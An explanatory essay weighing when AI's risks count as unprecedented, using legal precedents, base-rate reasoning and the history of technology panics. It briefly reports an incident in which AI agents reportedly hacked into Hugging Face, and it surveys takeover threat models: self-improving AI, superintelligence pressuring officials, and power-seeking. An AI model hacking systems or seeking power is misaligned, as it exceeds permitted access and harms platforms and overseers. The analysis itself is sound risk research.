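# When Is AI Exceptionalism Justified? Criteria for Judging Whether a Technology's Risks Are Unprecedented

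## What it means to call AI's risks exceptional

AI exceptionalism is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) differs so much from earlier technologies that their history is a poor guide to its risks, or that it needs special rules. People who warn that AI could escape human control usually hold some version of this view. Others answer that every new technology has raised fears, that most of those fears proved exaggerated, and that the same will be true of AI. A government that accepts AI exceptionalism has a reason to license or even halt some AI work, while one that rejects it can treat AI much like other products.

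In *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, a column for the Irish site TechCentral.ie, Boran (2026) compares alarm about AI to earlier scares over "bicycle face" (a strained look that Victorians thought women would get from cycling), "grey goo" (self-replicating nanomachines that eat the biosphere) and "Frankenfoods" (genetically modified crops). She predicts that in thirty years someone will write a column about the Great AI Panic of the 2020s. Her examples are all scares that came to nothing, so they can't show how often such fears prove justified. She concedes that it is new for the loudest alarms to come from the people who build the technology.

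Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) collect such headlines in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* One reports a filing in which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, warned of "existential risks to humanity"; another reports that some researchers think AI could kill everyone within a decade. They say the main promoters of these warnings are the chief executives, chief scientists and major investors of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and they take this as grounds for suspicion.

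### Three claims in one

People who say "AI is different" are usually making three claims at once. The first is that AI has properties that earlier technologies lacked. The second is that, because of those properties, we can learn little about AI from the record of earlier technologies. The third is that AI therefore needs special rules. People tend to argue for the first claim and assume the other two, which do not follow automatically.

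History can be a good guide to a technology even when the technology is new. Unlike the telephone, the internet let anyone on the network reach everyone else at almost no cost. Yet the legal scholar Tim Wu found that communications technologies, including the internet, tend to start out free and open and end up closed and proprietary, a pattern he could see only by studying them together.

Past experience can also be a poor guide to a new risk even when no special rules are needed. Suppose a chemist invents a poison unlike any other. Knowledge of arsenic won't help doctors much in treating the victim, but anyone who kills with the new poison still commits murder under the existing statute. Many laws, like this one, prohibit a harm regardless of how it is caused.

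### Two older disputes

Lawyers argued about whether new technologies were exceptional long before chatbots. In the 1990s, some enthusiasts held that the internet was a separate sovereign that no existing legal system could govern. The judge Frank Easterbrook disagreed and compared internet law to "the law of the horse". Many cases involve horse sales, veterinary care or people kicked by horses, but a course on these cases would miss the general principles that decide them.

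Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, took a position between these two. He defined a technology as exceptional when its spread into ordinary use "requires a systematic change to the law or legal institutions", either to preserve society's existing balance of values or, where necessary, to replace it. He thought that a new law alone was too low a bar, since dozens of American states already had laws on robots such as drones or driverless cars. Railways qualify because they led courts to adopt negligence quickly and widely as the measure of liability. The smallpox vaccine qualifies because it helped to launch a central part of American health administration, and radio qualifies because the United States created a separate commission for it in the 1920s.

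These examples show that "exceptional" is a much weaker claim than "unprecedented". Several technologies have passed Calo's test, and lawmakers facing the next one can study how earlier ones turned out. The test also concerns law rather than danger, so radio could pass it without posing any great threat to life.

Calo based his verdict on robots on their "essential qualities": they can do physical harm, they behave in unplanned ways, and people respond to them as social beings. Balkin (2015), in *The Path of Robotics Law*, objected to this method. Thirty years earlier, he wrote, people might have said that the essence of a mobile phone was making calls away from home. An observer of the internet in 1991 might have named anonymity and the irrelevance of borders, but by 1999 it was clear that states could control some of the traffic and that users were less anonymous than they had supposed.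 What looks distinctive about a technology depends on how people use it at the time and on which questions are hard to settle under existing law. If injuries by self-learning machines were easy to deal with legally, Balkin argued, lawyers would find self-learning less remarkable. By the same reasoning, a difference that looks decisive in 2026 may fade, and the most important difference may be one that nobody has listed.

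The dispute over "genetic exceptionalism" resembled the present one even more closely. In 1991 a task force attached to the Human Genome Project, the effort to read all of human DNA, began work on genetic information and insurance. Its members set out to show how genetic information differed from other health information. Thomas Murray, an ethicist who served on the task force, gives the result in *Is Genetic Exceptionalism Past Its Sell-By Date?*: "We failed." Murray named the idea to argue against it. He adapted the label from the earlier "HIV exceptionalism", according to Rothstein in *Genetic Exceptionalism and Legislative Pragmatism*.

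In a 1997 essay, Murray grouped the arguments for giving genetic information special treatment into three concerns. A genetic test can predict illness in a healthy person, it can reveal facts about relatives who never agreed to a test, and governments and others had abused genetic information before. He accepted that all three concerns were real but argued that they did not set genetic information apart, because an ordinary family history also predicts disease and exposes relatives, and because almost every illness is partly genetic. Special protection for test results would also produce odd outcomes. An insurer could not refuse a woman because she had tested positive for a BRCA mutation, which raises the risk of breast cancer, but it could refuse an untested woman whose relatives had the disease.

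George Annas and colleagues, who drafted a Genetic Privacy Act, disagreed. They called genetic information "uniquely powerful and uniquely personal", although Murray noted that they made this conditional on the special status people choose to give their genes. In 2019 Garrison and colleagues proposed a compromise, arguing that genomic tests share features with other medical tests but combine them in a distinctive way. The sceptical view had support among clinicians. *"Genetic Exceptionalism" in Medicine* (Green and Botkin, 2003) found no clear and significant distinction that would justify a different approach to genetic testing.

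Rothstein reports that, after the genome project began in 1990, nearly every American state prohibited genetic discrimination in health insurance. Legislators adopted these special rules while it was still, at best, seriously doubtful that the technology was different. The Congressional Research Service's *Genetic Exceptionalism* shows how easily this happens, because its definition of the term combines the separate claims that genetic information is inherently unique, that it should receive special consideration, and that the law should treat it differently.

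### Four questions to ask of a claimed difference

Neither Calo nor Murray offers a checklist, but their disputes suggest four questions that one can put to any difference claimed for AI.

1. Is it real? Some actual system has to have the property. Luccioni and LaCroix point out that "AI" can refer to a method, a model, a product or a machine that nobody has built, and that speakers slide from one to another without noticing.
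2. Is it absent from earlier technologies? Much of the case for genetic exceptionalism failed here, because family histories had been predicting disease all along.
3. Does it bear on the harm? Murray gives the example of a newborn with a BRCA1 mutation. The genetic link to the mother matters a great deal if the question is whether she should worry about her own risk. It matters much less if the question is whether an insurer may refuse to pay for treatment.
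4. Is it beyond existing institutions? A property can be real, new and dangerous and still be something that courts or regulators know how to handle.

One argument for treating AI as exceptional is that AI systems do things their makers did not foresee. Calo cites the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse of share prices on American markets in which automated trading probably played a part, as a case of programs reacting unpredictably to one another. This unpredictability was real and relevant to the harm, but ordinary trading software already had it, and regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. Unpredictability is therefore a weak reason to treat AI in financial markets as exceptional, judged by the second and fourth questions. It is a stronger reason in cases of physical injury, where a court has to ask whether the defendant could have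 foreseen the harm. Both Calo and Balkin expect software that surprises everyone to make that test harder to apply.

The same property can support exceptional treatment for one risk but not for another, which is a reason to distrust verdicts on AI as a whole. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, for example, Makrehchi (2025) expects societies to govern AI's typical effects with familiar tools such as audits and liability, as they did with earlier technologies, but thinks its rare and extreme outcomes could resemble those of nuclear weapons.

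### "Normal technology" and the reply to it

The most discussed case against exceptionalism is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They present their thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. They argue that AI is a tool, that people can and should stay in control of it, and that this requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. They expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades, because firms and institutions change slowly. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates the core of the thesis as a claim about causes. It argues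 that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, that many steps separate a more capable model from its effects on society, and that people can intervene at each step. It also argues that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that AI's social effects three to five years ahead are "anyone's guess", and they recommend resilience over attempts to predict and prevent every harm.

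*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI agents outdo people at virtually every task within about two years. Its central disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The group expects this loop to begin within two to ten years and to end with models so capable that present judgments of what AI can't do no longer hold. It therefore rejects the ideas that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress faces strict speed limits, and that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is meaningless or impossible. It also denies that control is enough without alignment (making systems' goals match what people want), and it objects to setting risks aside because they are speculative or not yet immediate. The group agrees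 that progress would be continuous, but argues that continuous progress can still be dangerous.

Both camps expect AI to change the world a great deal, so they are closer on some points than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor say that even self-improvement would not change their conclusion, because the bottlenecks are outside the AI itself. The AI Futures Project replies that a superintelligent system could help its owners get past those bottlenecks, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. They therefore disagree most about the fourth question, whether existing institutions would hold up against systems much more capable than today's.

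Neither text settles the question. The reply depends on the group's forecasts of a self-improvement loop that had not yet begun when the group wrote it. The guide calls its thesis "almost tautological" for readers who share its view of causes, so readers who doubt that view have little reason to be persuaded. A reader can also doubt the comparison with electricity without accepting any forecast of self-improvement. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), for example, objects that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet.

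### Who gains from the claim

Some critics think AI exceptionalism thrives because it is useful to AI companies. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that companies can use the novelty of AI to excuse themselves from ordinary legal duties. Their example is the July 2026 incident in which AI agents developed by OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. In their view, talk of "rogue" and "autonomous" agents made a company's security failure look like a quirk of the technology, when existing law on corporate responsibility, cybersecurity and product safety should have applied. *The Myth of AI Exceptionalism* similarly argues that the language of radical novelty and inevitable progress serves economic and political interests and hides how far AI continues older patterns.

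The Hugging Face example is better evidence about how people talk than about the law, because calling an agent "rogue" does not suspend any of those duties. But the worry has precedent. The early internet exceptionalists wanted existing governments kept out, and Congress, as Balkin recalls, gave online service providers special immunities that limited their liability for copyright infringement and harmful communication. Someone who calls AI exceptional may likewise want an exemption from existing rules, or may want stricter ones, such as a licensing regime.

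Luccioni and LaCroix are also suspicious of the stricter rules, because licences, thresholds on computing power and costly compliance procedures can favour large laboratories over small developers and open-source competitors, depending on how lawmakers design them. This is plausible, but if lax rules and strict rules both count as signs of corporate advantage, the theory becomes hard to test. Commercial motive also doesn't explain every warning. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves mention revered researchers who call AI an existential risk, and open letters with thousands of signatures. A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to discount what a company says about its own product, but the four questions about the product still need answers.

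### False alarms and missed warnings

The argument from past scares is about frequencies, which a smoke detector can illustrate. Suppose the detector in a flat has sounded fifty times, once because of a fire and forty-nine times with no fire, usually because of toast. The fifty soundings are the reference class, the past cases with which the tenant compares the next one. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class, here one fire in fifty, or 2%. A toast alarm is a false alarm, a warning of a harm that would not have come even if nobody had acted. If the tenant hears the alarm for the real fire, thinks of toast and stays in bed, that is a missed warning, one that was early and correct but that nobody acted on in time.

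The 2% is less certain than it looks. Perhaps on four of the forty-nine occasions a pan of oil had begun to smoke and would have caught fire if the tenant had not taken it off the heat. These averted harms look like false alarms afterwards because the flat did not burn, but if the tenant counts them, five of the fifty alarms signalled real danger, or 10%. The choice of class also changes the rate. If only five of the alarms came at night and one of those was the fire, the base rate for a night alarm is 20%. Even at 2%, the tenant should check, since that takes only a minute and a fire could destroy the flat.

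Now suppose a neighbour says the fifty earlier alarms are a poor guide to tonight's because the building got a new gas boiler last week. That is an exceptionalism claim. The neighbour may be right, or may make a similar claim every week.

Whether AI resembles the new boiler depends on several things that people can examine separately. One is which past cases they compare it with. Another is the record of warnings about earlier technologies and of warnings and reassurances about AI. The rest concern the danger: whether people could undo a mistake, how bad the worst outcome could be, whether harm could happen faster than people could respond, and whether a technology that acts without a person directing each step is a new kind of risk.

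## Choosing what to compare AI with

The tenant with the smoke detector could get a base rate of 2%, 10% or 20% from the same fifty alarms, depending on which alarms counted and how. Finding a base rate for AI is harder, because people don't agree on what kind of event the arrival of advanced AI would be. It would be a new technology, a new product, another thing that experts say could end humanity, and perhaps the appearance of a new kind of intelligent agent. Each description puts AI in a different reference class, and the average rates in those classes can differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

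### One event, many classes

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a fifty-year-old man will die within ten years. He smokes, runs marathons and lives in Glasgow. Smokers, marathon runners and Glaswegians die at different rates, and he belongs to all three groups.

Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that informative accounts of probability other than the frequency account have their own versions of this difficulty. His remedy is to treat every probability as conditional. The man has one chance of dying given that he smokes, another given that he runs, and so on, but no single chance overall. That removes the contradiction, but the insurer still has to pick one of these numbers to set a premium, and Hájek conceded that this practical problem remains.

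The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. If two classes give different estimates, as smokers and marathon runners might for a life insurer, the insurer should collect data on people who belong to both. This advice is little use for AI, because AI is the only member of both "new technology" and "new intelligent agent". *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, though they can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million customers can test which of several groupings predicts deaths best, but nobody can do that for an event that will happen only once.

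### Two attempts to count

In 2023 Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected dozens of rates that might apply to superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outdoes people across most kinds of mental work. He offered them as priors, estimates that a forecaster starts from and then adjusts in the light of the details. For human extinction within fifty years, his classes gave these figures:

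| Reference class | What he counted | Range | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, more intelligent species | Share of other species that died out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that looked threatening | Extinctions so far (none), combined with a prior | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems to date | Serious incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |
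| Known extinction threats | Estimated risk from asteroids, bioweapons and the like | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |

Much of the spread comes from choices made inside each class. About half of all megafauna species (very large animals such as mammoths) died out soon after humans arrived, which gives a rate of 50%. But there are eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so the average for a great ape is 6.25%. Averaging over the roughly 450 primate species instead gives 0.11%. Fossil evidence can't show which of these rates to use. All three also depend on a single newcomer, so they provide little evidence of how often newcomers behave as humans did.

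The other classes have weaknesses too, most of which he points out himself. Car recalls are far less severe than extinction. He counted at most a few dozen incidents in which AI systems had killed people, so extrapolating from them to eight billion deaths is close to guesswork, and he calls this class uninformative about extinction. The known threats are mostly natural accidents, with no agent behind them.

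He gave the species class the most weight and the known threats the next most. His estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted the classes. He concluded that the risk is large enough to take seriously, but that most classes don't suggest extinction is more likely than not. He also estimated the share of humanity's present resources that AGI would control, and there the averages rose to between 16% and 26%, partly because he included governments and corporations as a class, and they already control a large share of what people own and earn.

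*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, by the machine-learning researcher Steinhardt, counts disasters instead of inventions. He used a script to collect wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and episodes of forced labour from Wikipedia's lists, then looked for events that had killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade. He found eleven since 1500, which implies a chance of about 2% a year. Frequency fell roughly in proportion to severity, so he estimated the chance of a disaster that kills 10% of humanity at 0.2% a year, or about 5% over twenty-five years. All eleven events were epidemics, wars or famines. Technological disasters killed far fewer people.

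Steinhardt's data are rough. The rate of disasters appears to jump in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. Even famines show this pattern, though better farming should have made them rarer, so he thinks it very likely that records of earlier disasters are missing. The dataset also includes the Taiping Rebellion twice, once as a war and once as a famine. It is also unclear whether to measure the rate against time or economic growth. Steinhardt used years, but world output has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did between the year 0 and 1900. If economic growth is the better measure, people should expect many more disasters per decade now than in the past. He doubts that this fits the data but left the question open.

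Many technologies have never caused a catastrophe by Steinhardt's definition, which should lower the estimate for AI. But AI shares features with things that have caused catastrophes. It can copy itself and adapt quickly, as a pathogen does, and AI systems might learn to coordinate and seek power, as armies do. Steinhardt therefore expected AI to add ten percentage points to the 5%.

Those ten points are a judgment, since his data contain no count from which to calculate them. He started from catastrophes and looked for what their causes had in common, but a base rate for things that copy themselves would also have to include the many pathogens and invasive species that did little damage. He notes himself that most new pathogens don't wipe out their hosts. Still, his method has an advantage over sorting cases by label, because "spreads by copying itself" at least describes how a harm could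 become global, whereas "technology" covers both the zip and the hydrogen bomb.

### What "it has never happened" is worth

Even if none of fifty earlier technologies caused a global catastrophe, the fifty-first still might. If each of the fifty had carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, there would have been about a 60% chance that none of them caused one.

If an event has occurred *s* times in *n* trials, Laplace's rule of succession estimates its chance at the next trial as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If none of fifty technologies has caused a catastrophe, the estimated chance that the next one will is 1/52, or about 1.9%.

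The rule starts from a uniform prior, which treats every possible catastrophe rate *p* between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before anyone looks at the record. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of fifty safe technologies is (1 − *p*)^50. Low values of *p* make the record likely and so gain weight, while high values lose it. The average of *p* under the new weights is

∫ *p*(1 − *p*)^50 d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)^50 d*p* = 1/(51 × 52) ÷ 1/51 = 1/52,

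with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

We can also ask how high the catastrophe rate *p* could be without making the clean record surprising. The usual answer is the 95% upper bound, the value of *p* at which fifty safe technologies in a row would have only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 5.8%. The approximation 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of technologies, gives 6%. So a clean record of fifty is compatible with even a catastrophe rate of one in twenty.

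Both numbers depend on the choice of prior. The uniform prior implies that the first technology had a one-half chance of causing a catastrophe. Freitas-Groff used another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. With no events in *n* trials, it gives 1/(2 + 2*n*), or about 1% for fifty technologies, half of Laplace's figure. Someone who began with an estimate of 1 in 10,000, and held it as firmly as if it rested on 10,000 earlier cases, would end at 1 in 10,050, so the fifty technologies would barely change their estimate. When an event has never occurred, the estimate depends mostly on the prior, and Freitas-Groff suggests treating his own figures for extinction from this class as an upper bound.

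The calculation also assumes that AI and each of the fifty cases had the same unknown chance of ending in catastrophe. Suppose forty-five of the fifty were things like the bicycle and the umbrella, which could never have caused one. Only the other five cases are then informative, so Laplace's rule gives 1/7, or 14%, and the upper bound rises to 45%. If someone instead counts every model of every machine and reaches 500 cases, the rule gives 0.2%. Freitas-Groff's estimate of the chance of extinction within ten years also depended on how he counted. It was 4.5% when he counted broad categories of threatening invention and 0.5% when he counted inventions one by one. By his formula, those estimates correspond to about ten cases and about ninety.

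Anyone who claims that AI is exceptional denies that it is interchangeable with the other fifty technologies on the list. Laplace's rule assumes that it is interchangeable with them, so using the rule to refute the claim assumes the conclusion. The rule is still useful for estimating the probability if AI doesn't differ from the others in any relevant way, and that probability is already well above zero.

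Another assumption is that each technology's final outcome is already known. Nuclear weapons have not caused a global catastrophe, but they still exist, so it is premature to count them as a safe technology.

### Survivors and their records

Unlike other disasters, extinction leaves nobody to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this makes the historical record look safer than it should.

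Their argument can be illustrated with a thousand imaginary planets, each with an early human population. A supervolcano erupts on half of them and kills nine in ten of the populations there. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, 500 that had no eruption and 50 that had one. Geologists on the inhabited planets will find traces of an eruption on 9% of them, although the true rate was 50%. The deadlier the eruptions, the larger the gap. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and his co-authors wrote, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They were mainly concerned with natural hazards, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, whose frequency people estimate from traces on Earth.

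Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that the effect doesn't bias estimates of risk. He agrees that, once we take survival for granted, the true rate of eruptions is probably higher than the recorded rate. But survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare. He shows that the two cancel out, so the recorded rate is a fair guide to the true one.

A variation on the planets example shows why survival counts as evidence. Suppose every eruption kills everyone on the planet. Half the planets are dangerous, with a 50% chance of an eruption in each period, and half are safe, with a 1% chance. After ten periods, about 90% of the safe planets still have inhabitants, compared with about one in a thousand of the dangerous ones. An inhabitant who doesn't know which kind of planet she lives on should think it is very probably safe, even though no one on either kind could find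 a fatal eruption in her planet's past.

Thomas also tests the intuition behind the shadow. A woman who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes can't learn about smaller fish from her catch, and human history may seem to be such a net. But if she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is itself good evidence that there are no small fish. She should judge by all the evidence she has, and it doesn't matter that she could never have caught a small fish. In another example, a Martian studies Earth's past from a safe distance. The shadow doesn't affect her, because she could have discovered that Earthlings had died out. Yet she and an Earthling have essentially the same evidence about eruptions, so they should reach the same estimate. Thomas admits that a full analysis depends on contested choices about how people should reason from the fact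 that they are one person and not another.

For new technologies, the dispute matters less than it might seem, because the shadow could hide only catastrophes that left no survivors. A technological accident that killed a tenth of humanity would have left plenty of witnesses, and Steinhardt's list includes no such accident. If technologies often came close to causing human extinction, we would expect to see some smaller disasters as well.

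The greater weakness of the record is that it is short for recent technologies. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. In a calculation that Thomas defends, this favours an annual extinction risk of 1 in 100 million over one of about 1 in 14,000 by a factor of a million. That is strong evidence that the risk from natural hazards is low. Nuclear weapons have existed for only 81 years. If they had carried a 1% risk of extinction every year since 1945, humanity would still have had a 44% chance of surviving until now. So even if Thomas is right that survival is evidence of safety, it is weak evidence about a technology that has existed for a few decades or less.

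*Memetic Judo #1* lists replies to people who dismiss AI warnings as doomsday prophecy. One reply appeals to survivorship bias, since humanity can only go extinct once, but Thomas's argument weakens it. A better reply on the list questions which past warnings AI warnings should be compared with. Most failed prophecies of doom were religious, and of the warnings that many relevant experts supported, such as those about nuclear war and the ozone layer, most pointed to a real danger. But this narrower class contains only four warnings, which Will Petillo listed from memory.

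### The quarrel over the outside view

Forecasters call an estimate from similar past cases the outside view, and an estimate from the details of the case at hand the inside view. Freitas-Groff cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who wrote in 1993 that the outside view is much more likely to give a realistic estimate when people use both methods with equal skill. For example, someone predicting how long a Christmas shopping trip will take will usually be more accurate if they check how long the last ten trips took than if they plan the next one shop by shop.

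In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2005), an early writer on the dangers of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson (2005) debated whether AI can be forecast by comparing it with past cases. Yudkowsky held that no past situation was similar enough. He thought the method needs cases that are nearly repetitions of one another, not mere analogies, which people tend to choose after deciding what the answer ought to be. Hanson replied the same day that useful comparisons don't require such close similarity. For events that supposedly have no comparison class, he suggested using all the occasions on which someone predicted an event and said that nothing else was like it.

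Hanson's class is a clever choice because it includes every exceptionalism claim by definition, but its members are hard to count. People forget most of the failed predictions, which makes the success rate look too high. They also stop thinking of the successes as unprecedented. For example, a physicist who said in 1940 that one bomb could destroy a city was predicting something unprecedented, but by 1946 it was an ordinary fact.

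Yudkowsky's later post *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* also objects that people use the phrase to end debates that the evidence hasn't settled. In a passage that *Inside/Outside View* quotes, he points out that one year's Christmas shopping is much more like another's than the invention of the internet is like the invention of agriculture. If someone else would rather compare the internet with television, neither side can win by appealing to the outside view, and each can only say "I'm taking my reference class and going home!" A commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked why we shouldn't plot how contacts between societies have become more peaceful as their technology improved, and extend the line to "super-peaceful aliens". A forecaster who looked at the history of conquest instead would expect something very different.

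Forecasters call this exchange of rival comparisons "reference class tennis". Freitas-Groff thinks the objection is informative but doesn't defeat the method. Some classes are more plausible than others, the spread of results shows what range is reasonable, and comparing them shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. In his results, the people with most reason to worry are those who find the effect of humans on other animals the best comparison, so the two sides can focus on examining that comparison.

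In *Taboo "Outside View"*, the forecaster Kokotajlo (2021) proposed that people stop using the term "outside view". Two years earlier he had urged people to use the outside view far more, but he now thought the concept was doing more harm than good among people who discuss AI forecasts, because its meaning had expanded and people could easily abuse it. "Outside view" could mean a count of past cases, a single analogy, the extension of a trend, deference to experts or a general suspicion of strange ideas. He wanted people to say which of these they were doing.

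Some readers objected that people also misuse words such as "truth", and nobody proposes to ban those. One can agree that "outside view" should not be banned and still adopt Kokotajlo's habit. The evidence for the outside view comes from cases where someone counted how often something had happened in similar situations. It does not support dismissing a warning because it sounds like science fiction, even if the person dismissing it calls that the outside view.

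### Whether "AI is different" can be wrong

In 2026 a critic of arguments for AI risk took Hanson's suspicion further, charging that the premise "AI is different" can be used to dismiss any precedent, so nothing could count against it. If the record of past technologies is reassuring, the believer says that superintelligence falls outside that record. If firms and institutions usually slow a technology down, the believer says that a sufficiently intelligent system will find a way around them. And because nobody has specified the system in detail, the believer can always say it differs in whatever way the argument requires. The critic added that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even with full archives, so deductions about a machine nobody has seen should be even less reliable.

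Some people would say "AI is different" whatever happened in the next ten years, so their claim predicts nothing about those years. To make the claim testable, someone has to name the difference in advance, explain why it would keep a precedent from applying to AI, and say what other people should observe if the explanation is right. The AI Futures Project's forecast of recursive self-improvement comes close, since it includes both a mechanism and a deadline. The forecast is wrong if, by 2035, AI systems either can't do AI research or do it without speeding up progress.

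Naming a mechanism also helps show which precedents still apply. The history of electricity and the telephone is good evidence about how fast firms reorganise around a new tool. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI could take over all mental work, since neither technology had any means of doing so. A person can therefore accept the record on the first question and reject it on the second without being inconsistent.

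Such tests can check the steps that lead towards a catastrophe, but nobody can check the last step and report the result. An argument must connect the steps that people can observe to the one they can't, and the critic is right to be suspicious of such arguments.

Sceptics can also protect their view from evidence, because they can always find an older machine that did something comparable to a new AI capability. Those who claim that AI is like earlier technologies should say which observation would persuade them that the comparison had failed, just as those who claim the opposite should say what would change their minds.

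### Rules for choosing and mixing classes

No formula picks the right class for AI, but some habits make the choice harder to rig.

1. Fix the outcome and the unit first. Extinction, the death of a tenth of humanity and a loss of control have different base rates, and so do risks per year and risks per invention. Steinhardt's 2% a year and Laplace's 1.9% per technology look alike but measure different things.

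2. Write down what belongs in the class before checking how the cases ended. The description should be clear enough that an opponent could apply it and produce nearly the same list. "Technologies that people feared" fails this test unless it also says who feared them and how seriously.

3. Choose cases that share the route to the feared harm, and include those in which nothing happened. Someone who compares AI with new pathogens has to count the ones that died out in a single village along with the Black Death.

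4. Use several classes and publish the whole range. *Model Combination and Adjustment* deals with the common situation in which more than one outside view is available, and one of its readers recommends saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". Anyone who reports only an average should at least say which class produced most of it.

5. Choose the method of averaging on purpose. Freitas-Groff's fifty-year extinction figures have an arithmetic mean of about 4% and a geometric mean of about 0.03%, because the geometric mean gives very small numbers much more influence. If the doubt is about which class is the right one, the arithmetic mean, weighted by how plausible each class is, follows from the rules of probability. Suppose a person gives the species class (6.7%) a weight of one fifth and the known threats (0.005%) the other four fifths. The result is about 1.3%, and nearly all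 of it comes from the class that the person thinks is probably wrong. Rejecting an alarming comparison as unlikely is therefore not enough to make the risk negligible. The geometric mean makes more sense when the figures are several noisy estimates of the same quantity.

6. Adjust for named differences, and count each one once. If AI's ability to copy itself is the reason for comparing it with pathogens, that ability has already affected the estimate and can't raise it again. For every remaining difference, write down which way it moves the estimate, by roughly how much, and what observation would cancel the adjustment.

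## The record of warnings about earlier technologies

People who say that every new technology has caused a panic are usually thinking of novels, radio, comic books and television. Those panics did happen, and they followed much the same course. But their value as a base rate for AI depends on what people feared would happen and whether they were wrong.

### Panics over new media

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) divides the course of a technology panic into four stages. Orben, a psychologist, named the cycle after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth must forever push a boulder uphill because it always rolls back down.

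In the first stage, a technology spreads quickly and people link it to an existing problem, usually among the young. Many of them assume that technology shapes society and that society can do little to steer it. In the second stage, politicians take up the cause because it lets them defend children and stand up to an industry, but they leave the search for answers to scientists. In the third, scientists repeat old work because they have no general theory that carries over from the last technology. They start by asking whether the new one harms all children, and only later ask which children, which content and which uses. In the fourth, their results come too late to guide policy, a newer technology catches the public's attention, and the cycle restarts.

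Orben's first example is radio. Americans owned 1.5 million sets in 1923 and 44 million in 1940. By 1936 about nine in ten New York households had a radio, and children in those homes listened for one to three hours a day. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston published a study of hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. She judged more than half of them severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema, and compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. She reported that the children who consumed the most were more nervous, slept and ate worse, and had poorer general health.

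Orben finds nearly the same claims about social media. Academic papers and health bodies have compared it to drug use, and some psychologists blame social media and smartphones for teenage depression. In the decades between, critics blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency and television for violence. A psychiatrist's 1954 book on comics helped bring about restrictive laws, but teenage aggression remained a problem afterwards.

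These fears cover a narrow range. Nearly all are about media, and the people thought to be at risk are nearly always children or teenagers. The feared harms are addiction, anxiety, aggression and loose morals rather than death. The cycle is therefore useful for judging the next worry about children and their screens, but of little use for judging whether a new virus or weapon could cause mass death.

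The record of past warnings also doesn't show that the old fears were false. Orben complains that research almost never settles them. On her account, people stopped worrying about radio because television arrived, not because anyone had shown that radio was harmless. The fading of a fear is therefore weak evidence that it was groundless, and Orben thinks someone will eventually invent a technology that really is harmful.

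### Did people think trains would end the world?

The venture capitalist Sarah Guo, who doesn't fear that AI will destroy humanity, told the New York Times's DealBook Summit that trains and electricity were also once "considered the end of the world". A writer who does have that fear used a search engine and a chatbot to look for such predictions, but found only fears of local harm.

Victorian doctors speculated that the speed and jolting of trains could injure the brain and drive passengers insane. Some thought there might be a hidden epidemic of "railway madness", whose sufferers seemed healthy until they attacked other passengers. Newspapers spread the story, and some by-laws confined "insane persons" to a separate compartment. The alarm was false, even though it had medical backing.

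The fear of electricity was better founded. In 1889 John Feeks, a lineman in New York, touched what should have been a low-voltage telegraph wire and died at once. His body hung smouldering in the cables above the street for most of an hour. New Yorkers accused the lighting companies of putting profit before safety and demanded that they bury the wires. Around the same time, Thomas Edison told the public that the alternating current sold by his rival, George Westinghouse, was deadly. He seems to have believed it, but he also had a financial interest in direct current.

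This search was informal, and its author had a reason to hope it would find nothing. But Ben Landau-Taylor, a sceptic about AI doom, came to the same conclusion in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an essay published in Palladium in April 2026. He argues that the age of railways and electric light had no popular belief in a technological apocalypse. The nearest thing he found was the "coal question", the idea that industrial civilisation would end when coal ran out, which intellectuals discussed but the public hardly noticed.

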